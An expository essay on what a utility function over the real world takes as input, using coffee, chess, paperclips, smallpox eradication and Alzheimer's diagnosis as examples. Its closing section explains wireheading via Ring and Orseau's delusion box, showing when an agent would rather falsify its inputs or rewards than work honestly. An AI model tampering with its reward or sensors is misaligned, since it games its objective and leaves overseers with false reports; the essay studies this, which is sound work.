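# What a utility function over the real world takes as its input

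## What a utility function is a function of

A utility function assigns a number to each item in a set, called its domain, with higher numbers for items an agent prefers. Economists use utility functions to describe buyers and gamblers, philosophers use them to state what makes a choice rational, and artificial intelligence researchers use them to describe or set a machine's goals. Anyone who knows the rules of a board game can state the domain for that game, but nobody has shown how to write down in advance the domain for a goal in the ordinary world, even one as small as getting a cup of coffee.

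Decision theory needs numbers, and more than a ranking, because acts have uncertain results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. There are three outcomes: dry but encumbered, wet, and dry with free hands. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the walker does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. Let the chance of rain be 0.6 and the three utilities 5, 0 and 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Change the utilities to 4, 2 and 8, which keeps their order, and taking it has 4 while leaving it has 4.4, so the advice flips. The sizes of the gaps matter. But the example starts from a finished list of outcomes. A walker with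 a borrowed book in an outside pocket needs a longer list, and no amount of arithmetic with the formula will reveal the omission.

The best-known justification for maximising expected utility also starts from a finished list. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent who ranks lotteries, which are prospects with known chances of different outcomes. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* first lets X be a set of outcomes, then treats a lottery as a probability measure on X. It then gives four axioms: the agent can compare any two lotteries; its preferences do not run in a circle; if it ranks one lottery between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as the middle one; and mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that for any agent who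 satisfies these axioms, there is a function u on X such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u. Multiplying u by a positive number or adding a constant does not change the agent's choices.

The proof does not depend on what the members of X are. They may be cups of coffee, photographs of cups of coffee, or complete histories of the universe. An agent with orderly preferences among lotteries over photographs has a utility function over photographs, and the theorem gives no reason to think this choice of X is better or worse than any other.

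Economists traditionally attach utility to bundles of goods. *Utility*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory, argues that this is too narrow, because someone who wants tea wants to drink it and would not be satisfied by a certificate of ownership for a cup of tea locked in a safe. The chapter therefore attaches utility to propositions, or possible states of the world. Leonard Savage's version of decision theory instead separates outcomes from states, which are facts outside the agent's control that help determine the outcome. A theorist describing a person can let the utility function's domain contain whatever that person cares about, but someone building a machine has to specify the domain.

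### The coffee question

In *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?*, the forum user mlogan considers an AI that is to have utility 1 if you have coffee and 0 otherwise. mlogan asks how someone would actually give a machine this function, or any function about the real world chosen in advance, even an extremely foolish one. Discussions of this goal usually skip that question and focus on how badly a very capable machine would serve you if it pursued nothing else. The outputs are easy to specify, but the input is hard because "you have coffee" has to become a formal property of something. mlogan considers five ways to do this and finds fault with each.

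One could assume that the machine understands basic physics, and define having coffee by the locations and properties of atoms. A crude definition, easy to produce, might require the atoms of your body to be close to a mixture of atoms with the composition of coffee, but spilling hot coffee on you would satisfy it. mlogan worries about clever definitions with a loophole that their author did not foresee, since nobody competent would use a crude one, and sees no way even to begin writing a definition without such loopholes. mlogan adds that nobody would build a cat recogniser from a formal definition of "cat" in terms of pixels, and that anyone who had that definition would not need the AI. However, a trained cat recogniser is itself a formal function from pixels to numbers, so serviceable functions of this kind exist, although nobody can write one out by hand or list beforehand the pictures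 that it will get wrong. The objection gives good grounds for thinking that a definition in atoms is very hard to write, but does not establish that there is none.

Feedback would make the definition unnecessary. The machine would try things, and after each attempt you would tell it whether you have coffee. mlogan treats this as a different subject because nobody would have specified a utility function in advance. That limits the scope of the question but doesn't rule out feedback as a way of building something useful.

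If the machine already understands ordinary language, the designer could instead ask it for coffee. mlogan says this begs the question, because it assumes that the machine turns sentences into formal utility functions and has a motive to maximise them. The designer would then have to install a utility function worth 1 when the machine does all this and 0 otherwise. That function looks far harder to formalise than coffee. This regress holds only if somebody must write the motive as a utility function. Developers can train a system to follow instructions by going back to feedback and examples, but then they have no formal function to prove anything about.

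In mlogan's view, using a formal language instead of English makes matters worse. The problem of motive remains, and somebody must also formalise the predicate "I have coffee", which was the original task, before the machine can receive it.

The last proposal is to bypass the question, on the grounds that a human could, in principle, slavishly maximise a simple utility function, so systems that do so can exist. mlogan replies that this person would either have to formalise the function, which raises the same question again, or rely on human intuitions about what it means to have coffee, in which case they aren't an example of an agent maximising a formal function fixed beforehand. This reply seems right, but people bring one another coffee every day without defining what that means, so a goal can evidently guide behaviour even when nobody has written out its domain.

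mlogan allows one exception, for machines whose business is a formal system in the first place, such as a program that plays Go or searches for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. A commenter protested that programmers specify goals all the time, and had that very morning written code to insert an entry into a database. mlogan replied that a database is a formal system as well. Another commenter accepted the main point and went further, placing most of the difficulty of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, in exactly this step from formal preferences to the real world.

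### Describing an agent and designing one

mlogan concedes in a footnote that, for any agent that acts coherently enough, some utility function describes its preferences. This does not show that a designer can build an agent with a known function chosen beforehand.

The first claim is easy to make, as *Utility* illustrates with a concert ticket. Emily will not pay £70 to hear her favourite band. A neighbour sells her a ticket for £50, the concert sells out, and she then refuses an offer of £70 for the ticket. If the domain consists only of what Emily owns, a ticket or some money, she appears to value the ticket at less than £70 and later at more. If it also records how she came to be without a ticket, the inconsistency disappears, because giving up a ticket after looking forward to the evening is a different outcome from never having had one. An observer can always enrich the domain in this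 way. Any pattern of behaviour maximises expected utility if we suppose that the agent has a basic desire to display exactly that pattern. The chapter does not conclude that the theory is empty, because independent evidence about what people want limits the desires an observer can plausibly attribute to them. Players in a world chess championship, for example, presumably want to win.

This freedom is of no use to a designer. A function that assigns 1 to whatever the machine turns out to do and 0 to everything else fits the machine perfectly, but an observer can specify it only after the machine has acted, so nobody can use it to build the machine.

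mlogan infers that if nobody can give a machine a chosen utility function about the real world, then formal results about utility functions, for example on machines that disable their own off switches, do not matter in the real world. This goes too far. A theorem that holds for every utility function in some broad class applies to any machine whose behaviour fits a function in that class, whether or not anyone knows which. What would lose its point is the narrower project of designing a particular function and proving that it leads to good results.

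### A robot in a kitchen

Proposals for a utility function's domain use a few technical terms, explained here with the example of a kitchen robot. The robot has a camera and a gripper with a force sensor, and its task is to make sure you have coffee. An observation is what the robot receives through its sensors at one step, in this case one camera frame and one force reading. The robot's interaction history is the full sequence of its actions and observations since it started, such as reaching for the pot, seeing its gripper close, lifting, and feeling the weight.

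The robot also has a world model, an internal representation of its surroundings that it uses to predict the effects of its actions. For example, the model predicts that if the robot tips the pot, a dark surface will rise in the mug and the pot will get lighter. The model's ontology is the kinds of things and states that make it up. One robot's model may contain mugs, liquids and people, while another's may contain only patches of coloured surface. A third may be a trained network whose numbers don't correspond to anything a person could name. A latent variable is a quantity in the model that the robot infers and never observes directly. For example, the robot can't see how much coffee is in a closed steel pot, so it infers the amount from the pot's weight and its memory of the brewing.

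This robot always has to infer whether you have coffee. A mug of coffee and a mug of brown dishwater can produce the same frame, and a function of single frames must then assign both mugs the same number.

The standard idealised agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised and which no real computer could run. At each step AIXI performs an action and receives a percept, consisting of an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every computable environment, meaning every program that might be producing its percepts, and gives more weight to simpler ones. It then chooses actions to maximise the expected sum of its future rewards, discounted over time. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains that the programs' outputs have a known meaning, as predictions of sensor data, but that there is no general rule for finding an outside thing such as a diamond in their workings, so a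 designer can make AIXI maximise only direct functions of its input. A commenter on *agi will have learnt utility functions* concluded, while admitting possible confusion, that AIXI "has no utility function", because its rewards come from outside. Yet a discounted sum of rewards assigns a number to an interaction history, so one can equally say that AIXI has a utility function over histories and that its designer has left the numbers to whoever controls the reward channel. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) takes this second view further. It keeps histories as the domain but replaces the sum of rewards with any continuous function of the history, partly because a utility function that users can specify may be desirable for alignment.

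### Four requirements on a domain

A usable measure for comparing one domain with another must meet four requirements. They are based on the difficulties above and are not axioms.

1. The domain contains what the designer cares about. If two situations differ in a way that matters, they must be different items, or no function on the domain can separate them. *Utility* has a related notion, a "concern", which is a proposition that specifies everything the agent ultimately cares about. For someone who wants only to be free of pain and to be rich, "free of pain" is too coarse to be a concern, since it covers both the rich and the poor case.
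2. A designer can write the domain down in advance, together with the function on it, precisely enough for a machine to use. This is mlogan's demand. A designer who lets the machine learn the function from examples gives it up, and needs some other assurance that the machine has learned the intended one.
3. The agent can estimate which item in the domain it faces or will bring about. Estimating asks for less than computing the utility of a complete world. As *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues, an agent can get by if it knows how to update its expectations as it goes along.
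4. The domain keeps its meaning when the agent's model changes. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, describes an agent whose goal refers to states or entities in its model and which then replaces that model with a better one. The old goal may have no definite meaning in the new terms, and de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The kitchen robot would face one if an upgrade replaced "liquid in mug" with a description in which neither liquids nor mugs appear.

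It is easy to meet some of these at the expense of others. Camera frames are simple to write down and the robot has them to hand, but they run coffee and dishwater together. The candidates that researchers have proposed differ mainly in which requirement they find hard:

- Observations: the function scores what the sensors deliver, such as a frame that shows a full mug in front of you.
- Interaction histories: it scores the whole sequence of actions and observations, so that a mug the robot filled can count differently from one it found full.
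- Physical configurations: it scores complete descriptions of the world in the terms of basic physics, and has to pick out the ones in which you have coffee.
- States of a learned model: it scores the values of latent variables, in the hope that one of them stands for the coffee in your mug.
- Propositions: it scores "you have coffee" itself, without a complete description of any world in which that is true.
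- Computations: it scores which programs run, or what they output, whatever matter happens to carry them out.
- Descriptions in words: a reward model, meaning a trained network that gives scores to situations or texts, stands in for a function that nobody has written.

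## Three goals compared: winning at chess, making paperclips, curing a disease

What a designer knows about an agent's environment partly determines how much of the agent's utility function the designer can write in advance. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, distinguishes three cases. In the first, which includes chess, the designer knows everything that can happen and programs a complete model into the agent from the start. In the second, the designer knows something about the environment, but it is too complex and changeable to program in full. Hibbard thinks the physical world can reasonably be placed in this category. In the third, the designer knows nothing about the environment.

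A designer with complete knowledge of the environment can write the utility function in terms of the model. Hibbard argues that a designer with no knowledge has no sound way to write one, whatever domain they choose. They could let the environment send the agent rewards, but to know that those rewards are an accurate guide to what the agent should do, they would already have to know something important about the environment. Scoring the agent's observations directly is no easier, because the designer cannot tell good observations from bad ones without knowing what produces them.

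For the physical world, Hibbard has the designer write specifications, which may be text descriptions, images, sounds or tables of numbers. The agent matches these to structures in its learned world model and computes utility from the result. In one of his examples, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find John Smith in its model, perhaps from a name, an address and some photographs, and then determine whether he is healthy. If nothing in the model fits, the agent fails or continues learning in case something fits later. Hibbard assumes that an algorithm for the matching exists and does not discuss how it would work.

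On this scheme, winning at chess is a goal in a fully known environment, while paperclips and diseases belong to the partly known physical world. But the scheme classifies environments, and a goal can be hard to specify even in an environment the designer knows completely. Suppose someone asks a chess program to play a beautiful game. The program has a perfect model of chess, but the rules don't define "beautiful", so the model doesn't help score the result. Similarly, a perfect simulation of the physical world would contain every atom of every paperclip without marking which atoms belong to one. Winning at chess is easy to specify because the model is complete and the rules define winning.

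### Winning at chess

The domain for winning at chess is the set of positions in which the rules end the game. A designer can write the whole utility function in three lines:

- U(s) = 1 if the opponent is in checkmate in s.
- U(s) = ½ if s is a draw.
- U(s) = 0 if the agent is in checkmate in s.

A player is in checkmate when an enemy piece attacks the king and no legal move ends the attack. A short program can test this by trying each of the finitely many legal moves, and any two correct programs will give the same answer.

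A position has to include slightly more than a photograph of the board shows. Suppose Black has only a king, on the corner square a8, and White has a queen on b6. If it is Black's turn, the game is a draw, because nothing attacks the king and Black has no legal move. If it is White's turn, the game continues. The position therefore has to include whose turn it is and, for other rules, which castling moves remain possible and how often the same position has occurred. Players can also resign, agree to a draw or run out of time, and the designer has to add these endings to the three lines or exclude them. But the rules of chess list all these details, so the designer doesn't have to discover them.

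The designer must choose what a draw is worth. At ½, the program is indifferent between a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing. At ⅓, it prefers the gamble. This choice changes the program's preferences but not the domain of its utility function. The material of the pieces doesn't matter either, since a game on a wooden board and the same game in a computer's memory end in the same position.

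Chess programs rely on rougher scores while they play because they can rarely calculate to the end of the game. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored unfinished positions with rules people had written, partly by counting pieces. AlphaGo, a later program for the board game Go, used a neural network that had learned to estimate who would win. Such a score is a surrogate measure, a quantity used in place of the outcome someone cares about because it is quicker or easier to obtain. Surrogates can mislead in chess too. In an old opening trap called Légal's mate, Black captures White's queen, the most valuable piece on the board, and is checkmated two moves later. But the programmer can always correct the score by playing the game out and checking who won under the rules of chess, which take almost no effort to apply.

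All this holds only while the goal is only about the game. In *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?*, mlogan, who also raised the coffee question, suspects that a superintelligent machine told to be as good at chess or Go as possible might start turning all available matter into a computer. That instruction is about the machine's future strength, and the set of chess positions does not include matter. A designer who gives that instruction has moved, perhaps without noticing, from a goal about positions to one about the physical world. Similarly, someone who wants a robot to win tournaments has to decide whether it may bribe its opponent, which the three lines above do not cover.

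A commenter on the same page pointed out that AlphaGo finds winning moves even though it seems unlikely to know what Go is or what winning means. The goal can still be specified because the program needs only a function that gives the right number for each final position, which people interpret as a win or a loss.

### Counting paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that makes as many paperclips as it can, to illustrate how a very capable system might harm everyone by pursuing a pointless goal. mlogan has the same doubt about specifying this goal as about specifying the coffee goal.

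An attempt might look like this:

U = Σ C(x),

where the sum runs over the objects x in a region R at a time T, and C(x) is 1 if x is a paperclip and 0 otherwise. The arithmetic is trivial, and all the difficulty is in C, R, T and the word "object".

Suppose the designer defines C by the material of the wire and the shape of its bends. A clip scaled down to a tenth of its size in every dimension needs only a thousandth of the steel, so the machine can make a thousand times as many clips from the same wire. It gains by shrinking them further until they no longer fit the definition. If the designer adds a minimum length, every clip will be exactly that long. If the designer requires that the object can hold paper together, the definition must also specify how many sheets it must hold, for how long, and what "can" means for a clip that nobody ever puts on paper.

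A paperclip pried slightly open can still hold a few sheets, but one straightened to press a reset button is just a piece of wire. If C can only be 0 or 1, then at some point a tiny extra bend must drop it from 1 to 0. A sliding scale removes the jump, but then two clips that score 0.5 each are worth as much as one good clip, and the machine will make whichever takes fewer resources.

Because clips can be melted down, the designer has to choose between counting the clips that exist and counting the clips that the machine has made. Suppose each clip weighs one gram and the machine has a kilogram of steel. If the score counts existing clips, the machine can reach 1,000. If the score counts every clip made, the machine can melt the clips down and make them again, and after ten rounds it will have a score of 10,000 with only 1,000 clips in existence. The designer also has to decide whether a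 long wire bent into a million clip shapes counts as one object or a million, since the machine could save time by leaving the wire uncut if each shape counted as a clip.

A simulated clip is a computer model that has the right shape and holds simulated paper. If simulated clips count as paperclips, making them in computer memory may well take fewer resources than making clips from steel. Most people would say that they do not count, but the designer can exclude them only if the utility function's domain distinguishes a steel clip from data about one.

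The choice of region R and time T also changes what the machine does. If R is a warehouse, carrying clips in from next door is as good as making them. If R is every place the machine's actions could ever reach, its goal covers other planets too. If T is next Friday, the machine has no reason to make clips that will last until Saturday, so the designer may prefer to count clips over a longer period.

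Despite all this, the paperclip goal is about as simple as a goal in the physical world can be. It concerns one kind of object. It is also additive, meaning that if A and B are separate regions, the utility of both together is U(A) + U(B). The designer therefore needs only a test for whether a small piece of matter is a clip, and doesn't have to specify how a clip in one city affects the value of a clip in another. Nothing else affects the utility, so the domain can leave out people, laws and the weather, although the machine will still need to model them to make its plans.

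Another advantage of the paperclip goal is that nobody's interests depend on the details. A designer who sets the minimum length at two centimetres cannot be wrong, because there is no fact about how long a clip should be. The designer can settle every doubtful case above by picking an answer.

These choices still do not add up to a formal definition. To apply "a piece of steel wire at least two centimetres long, with three bends", the machine needs some way to identify what "piece", "steel", "wire" and "bend" refer to in its world model. A designer's decision about chess is complete once it is written in the terms of the rules, whereas a decision about the physical world is an English sentence that someone still has to connect to whatever the machine's model contains. Researchers often discuss diamonds instead of paperclips because a lattice of carbon atoms seems closer to the vocabulary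 of physics.

A factory can count its paperclips with a camera and a trained classifier, because the conveyor belt carries only good clips, bad clips and a little scrap. But a machine that searches all possible arrangements of matter for the highest count will reach objects that no inspector has ever had to judge, and the classifier's outputs for those objects will determine what the machine builds.

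### Smallpox and a test for eradication

For one disease, governments did agree on a test of success. On 8 May 1980 delegates from all 155 member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) accepted the conclusion that smallpox was gone from the whole world. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of the history *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, explains the criteria behind that decision, which a WHO committee set out in 1971:

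- Eradication means the elimination of clinical illness caused by variola, the smallpox virus.
- At least two years must pass after the last known case.
- During that time, active surveillance must be good enough to detect any infections.
- Cases that arrive from elsewhere do not count against the country if it identifies and contains them.
- The term applies only to a whole continent or to the world, because smallpox passes so easily between countries.

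A WHO group had adopted the two-year period in 1967 without much discussion, and according to the chapter, the choice was arbitrary. By 1971, experience suggested that the period was realistic. In countries with reasonably effective programmes, health workers found any remaining pockets of disease within 12 months of the apparent end of transmission. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, officials discovered outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after they thought transmission had stopped, well within the 104 weeks required by the rule.

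A country with poor surveillance will also report no cases, so the WHO had to check how well each country had searched, as well as what it found. National authorities prepared reports on how they had eliminated the disease and how well they could detect it. They looked for unreported cases, surveyed people for pockmarks, kept registers of rumoured cases and offered rewards for reporting new ones. Commissions of international experts, independent of both the government and the WHO, then visited and checked the evidence.

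This test works because the smallpox virus had no animal reservoir and did not lie dormant in people, and infections without symptoms were rare and did not spread. So if nobody was visibly ill, there was no naturally occurring smallpox. The chapter notes that such a test would be impossible for plague or tuberculosis. Plague persists in rodents, and tuberculosis can remain in a person's body for years without symptoms. A discovery can also remove such a goal altogether, as happened with yellow fever. It had been a candidate for global eradication since 1915, but in the mid-1930s scientists realised that animals also carried the virus, and health authorities in the Americas turned to eradicating the mosquito that spread it in cities.

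The committee also left the destruction of all virus stocks out of its definition of eradication, although some experts had wanted it included. According to the chapter, nobody could have enforced this in every laboratory freezer in the world, whereas officials could verify the end of transmission between people. The choice mattered in 1978, when an outbreak in Birmingham, England, was linked to experiments on the virus at the city's university. The global certification commission treated the outbreak like an imported case, and it did not affect the certification.

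The smallpox criteria come close to a utility function that a designer could write in advance, with the value 1 when a continent meets them and 0 otherwise. However, a government that killed everyone with a suspicious rash could also have reported two years without a case. The criteria did not need to exclude this because the people using them already agreed on a great deal else. Eradication is also different from a cure, since a person whom smallpox had blinded in 1970 was still blind in 1980.

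### Who has Alzheimer's disease

Doctors could agree on who had smallpox, but they do not agree on who has Alzheimer's disease. Its characteristic features in the brain are plaques of a protein fragment called amyloid and tangles of another protein called tau. Doctors can detect both indirectly through biomarkers, which are measurable signs in brain scans, spinal fluid or blood. They dispute whether someone with these signs but a normal memory has the disease.

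*Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), from a workgroup of the Alzheimer's Association, a charity in the United States, defines the disease as a biological process that begins while people have no symptoms. One abnormal result on any sufficiently accurate test from a group called Core 1 is enough for a diagnosis. Core 1 includes amyloid scans and certain tests of spinal fluid and blood. Under these criteria, people with abnormal results and normal cognition already have the disease and are at risk of developing symptoms.

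The workgroup first had to show that an abnormal test reliably indicates the brain changes. In a large American autopsy database, it looked at people whose brains had moderate or frequent plaques, roughly the level that a scan can detect. Of the 4,637 who had had symptoms, 95% also had enough tangles to meet the pathologists' standard for intermediate or high Alzheimer's changes. Of the 252 without symptoms, 74% did. The workgroup compared the disease to a slow cancer that doctors can detect years before it causes symptoms. Many people die with these brain changes but without symptoms, which the workgroup attributes to something else killing them first. As support, it cited Down syndrome, in which virtually everyone has the brain changes by their mid-forties and one study estimated the lifetime risk of dementia at 95%.

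The International Working Group, made up of Alzheimer's researchers, has published its own criteria since 2007 and rejects this definition for clinical use. In *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct* (2024), Dubois, Villain and colleagues require both objective cognitive deficits and positive biomarkers for a diagnosis. They accept the comparison with cancer for people with Down syndrome or certain rare mutations, who almost always develop symptoms, but not for most others. They cite an estimate that a 65-year-old man with a positive amyloid test has a 21.9% lifetime risk of Alzheimer's dementia, only 1.7 times the risk of a man the same age who tests negative. They therefore recommend telling most people with normal cognition and positive biomarkers that they are at risk. They reserve the label "presymptomatic" for the few whose decline is almost certain, such as people with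 amyloid plaques and tau that has spread through the outer layers of the brain. *Disentangling risk of progression and clinical trajectories in preclinical AD* (Villain, 2025) puts the risk of progression at 5–31% for people with amyloid alone and calls the outlook near-deterministic for people with both amyloid and widespread tau.

The autopsy figures show that the tests detect the brain changes they are meant to detect, but not that those changes will lead to dementia in an ordinary person's lifetime. The International Working Group has the better evidence on that question. The low risk does not refute the biological definition, though, because a condition can be a disease even if most people who have it die of something else. The two groups largely agree about the facts but disagree about which ones should determine what counts as the disease. Both groups advise against routine testing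 of people with normal cognition outside research.

According to Dubois and colleagues, the biological definition would allow a large prevention trial to use a biomarker as its main measure of success, perhaps without showing any benefit to patients' thinking, while their own definition would require that benefit. A designer who wants a machine to cure Alzheimer's disease would also have to choose between these definitions. If a drug clears every trace of plaques and tangles from people with normal memories, it has removed a disease under the biological definition but at most a risk under the clinical one. If another drug restores lost memory but leaves the plaques, everyone who takes it still has Alzheimer's disease under the biological definition.

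The biological definition also needs a numerical threshold for "abnormal". The tests give a continuous range of values, and Jack and colleagues suggest two cutpoints, with an indeterminate zone between them in which a doctor might order further tests. The best cutpoint depends on what the test is for and how common the disease is among the people tested. A utility function with a single cutpoint would credit a machine for moving a patient from just above the cutpoint to just below it, even if the difference were smaller than the test's error.

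The definition of Alzheimer's disease has also changed. *Changing definitions of disease* reports nine revisions of the diagnostic criteria by three groups since 2007. Before 1970, the name covered only dementia that began early in life. Jack and Frisoni (2026), in *Alzheimer's Association Workgroup*, regard the differences between the two current sets of criteria as more than "just semantics" and call a unified definition essential. A machine given one year's criteria would be working towards a goal that its designers might revise before it finished.

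### When a surrogate improves

Amyloid is attractive as an input because a scanner can measure it in an afternoon, while cognitive decline takes years. But a drug can score very differently on the two, as lecanemab, an antibody that removes amyloid from the brain, did. In its main trial, which van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues reported in 2023, 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease received the drug or a placebo for 18 months. Average amyloid fell from about 78 to about 23 in the lecanemab group and rose slightly in the placebo group, on a scale where 100 is typical of mild Alzheimer's dementia. On an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, where higher scores are worse, the lecanemab group worsened by 1.21 points and the placebo group by 1.66.

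The drug removed about 70% of the amyloid and slowed the decline in how well people were coping by about 27%. The benefit was statistically clear, although doctors still argue about whether patients would notice a difference of 0.45 points. Amyloid was an even worse guide to patients' benefit with another antibody, gantenerumab. Dubois and colleagues note that at high doses it cleared as much amyloid as aducanumab, a drug that regulators had approved, but had no clinical effectiveness. A utility function that took only the amyloid scan as its input would have scored these two drugs about equally.

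A surrogate can also improve while patients come to harm. In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and many prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. The investigators first gave each patient a drug and admitted to the main trial only those whose extra beats it had suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug or take a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

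The extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them, but doctors wrongly inferred that suppressing them would prevent death. A treatment can affect the outcome in ways the surrogate doesn't measure, and these drugs probably made other, fatal rhythm disturbances more likely. An agent whose utility function takes the surrogate as its input has no reason to avoid such treatments, and it will prefer them whenever they are the easiest way to improve the surrogate. A chess programmer can correct a bad score by playing out the game, whereas the doctors needed a randomised trial, in which patients died, to discover their mistake.

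### What a cure has to take into account

Replacing the surrogate with the real outcome still leaves a problem if we state that outcome in the obvious way, as "nobody has the disease". In logical form, this is "for every person x, x does not have the disease", which is true if there are no people. The smallpox criteria have the same problem, since an empty continent has no clinical illness.

Other ways of counting have related faults. Suppose that 10 people in a town of 100 have a disease. If a machine cures five of them, five patients remain, and if all ten die, none remain. A utility function that falls with the number of patients therefore ranks the ten deaths above the partial cure and level with a complete cure. Using the share of healthy people in the town has the same fault, since the share is 95% after the partial cure and 100% after the deaths. Using the number of healthy people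 correctly ranks the partial cure above the deaths, because it leaves 95 healthy people rather than 90. But if the ten patients die and twenty healthy children are born, the town has 110 healthy people, so this outcome ranks above a complete cure, which would leave 100.

To exclude such results, the input has to contain a good deal more than the presence or absence of a disease:

- Persons and their identity. The goal is that these ten patients become well, so the domain has to track each of them from before the treatment to after it. Hibbard's John Smith is a simple case, since the machine must not succeed by finding a healthier man with the same name. Alzheimer's disease makes it harder, because a treatment might restore a patient's ability to form memories without bringing back the old ones, and the family might not agree that they had the same person back.
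- Health. The input needs a measure of how well people can think, move and live, as well as a test for the disease. For Alzheimer's disease this would include the brain changes and the patient's abilities separately, and somebody would have to decide how much each one matters.
- Side effects. In the lecanemab trial, scans showed swelling or fluid in the brain in 12.6% of those on the drug and 1.7% of those on placebo. A domain that contains only the target disease cannot register this, and side effects can occur in any organ, so the designer cannot list them all beforehand.
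- Consent. A patient who agreed to an operation and one whom doctors forced into it may have identical bodies a year later. The difference lies in what happened earlier, so a description of the patient's final condition will miss it.
- Time. The smallpox criteria required two years without a case, and the lecanemab trial lasted 18 months. A designer has to say how long patients must stay well, and whether ten good years now are worth more than twelve later.
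- What would have happened otherwise. Take 100 men of 65 with positive amyloid tests and give them sugar pills. On the estimate that Dubois and colleagues cite, about 78 of them will never develop Alzheimer's dementia. A machine that scores a point for each man who stays free of it would get 78 points for doing nothing.

The last item also limits what a real treatment could achieve. If a drug lowered the men's risk from 21.9% to about 13%, the risk for men with negative tests, it would spare roughly nine in a hundred. Nobody could say which nine, because no one can observe the same man both with and without the drug. The machine would have to estimate what would have happened to people in a world where it had not acted, and the utility function's domain would have to include that world as well as the actual one.

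None of these items can be added up the way paperclips can. A side effect can cancel the value of a cure, and a patient's refusal can make a successful operation wrong. The designer also can't settle doubtful cases arbitrarily, as they could with a paperclip's minimum length, where a wrong choice harms nobody. Drawing the line between health and illness in the wrong place can harm patients.

| | Winning at chess | Making paperclips | Curing a disease |
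|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer knows about the environment | Everything, from the rules | Part of it | Part of it |
| What the utility function takes as input | The final position, with whose turn it is and a few other details | The clips in a chosen region at a chosen time | Particular people, their health and consent over time, and how they would have fared without treatment |
| How the parts combine | One result per game | By addition | No agreed rule |
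| How to settle a doubtful case | Apply the rules | Pick any answer, then connect it to the machine's model | Argue about what matters to patients, then connect the answer to the machine's model |
| A convenient surrogate | Value of the pieces captured | Number of clips a camera detects | Amyloid on a scan, or extra heartbeats |
| How to find out that the surrogate is wrong | Play out the game | Inspect the objects | Run a randomised trial and wait |

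## Utility computed from what the agent observes

A designer who can't list everything a cure has to account for could score the machine's sensor readings instead. Suppose the kitchen robot's camera has a million pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey. There are then 256^1,000,000 possible frames, too many for anyone to look through. But the designer knows exactly which frames are possible before the robot has seen anything, and a program can compute a number from any of them.

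This set also stays the same when the robot changes its theories. The robot may at first explain its frames in terms of mugs and liquids, and later in terms of molecules, but a frame is the same grid of numbers under both theories. For this reason, de Blanc describes a utility function over an agent's inputs as a way to avoid ontological crises, in which an agent abandons the model its goal was defined in. AIXI has a utility function of this kind, since it maximises the reward on its input channel.

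De Blanc still finds the approach unsatisfactory. People build machines to change something outside the machine, and a reward is only a proxy for that change. The agent may also try to manipulate the system that produces the reward.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), examined what an agent would do if it could manipulate its own inputs. They modelled this ability as a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. Each step goes as follows:

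1. The agent chooses an ordinary action, such as reaching for the coffee pot, together with a program for the box.
2. The environment responds to the ordinary action and produces an observation.
3. The box runs the agent's program on that observation and may change it.
4. The agent receives the result and computes its utility from it.

The program initially passes every observation through unchanged. The box represents any way an agent could alter its inputs, from holding a photograph of a full mug in front of the camera to rewriting the memory that stores the reward. Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains and neglected to eat.

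Suppose each observation includes a reward between 0 and 1. The agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let p be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that its environment contains such a box, and let r be the average reward it expects from honest work if there is one. As Hibbard reports the argument, two bounds apply:

- Value of using the box ≥ p × 1
- Value of not using the box ≤ p × r + (1 − p) × 1

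Both bounds lean towards honest work. The first gives the agent nothing for trying to use a box that doesn't exist, and the second supposes that honest work earns the full reward of 1 if there is no box. The box is certain to be the better choice when p > pr + 1 − p, which rearranges to

p > 1 / (2 − r).

If honest work earns an average of r = 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. At p = 0.5, using the box is worth at least 0.5 and honest work at most 0.8, so the bounds don't settle which is better. At p = 0.8, using the box is worth at least 0.8 and honest work at most 0.68, so the agent will use the box. The agent might switch at a p well below 0.71, because the bounds favor honest work so heavily. If honest work earned 0.6 whether or not there was a box, the agent could switch as soon as p passed 0.6. A higher r raises the threshold, to about 0.91 at r = 0.9, but the threshold stays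 below 1 unless honest work earns the maximum.

Hibbard adds that the agent can bring p as close to 1 as it likes by exploring, and that the argument does not depend on how the agent assigns probabilities. More accurate beliefs therefore offer no protection, because an agent with accurate beliefs will expect to find a box if there is one.

These arguments are not complete proofs, as Hibbard notes, despite their formal style. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. One weak point is the assumption that the agent has already explored enough to make p as high as the argument needs. An agent that never tries the relevant actions may never discover that it can alter its inputs.

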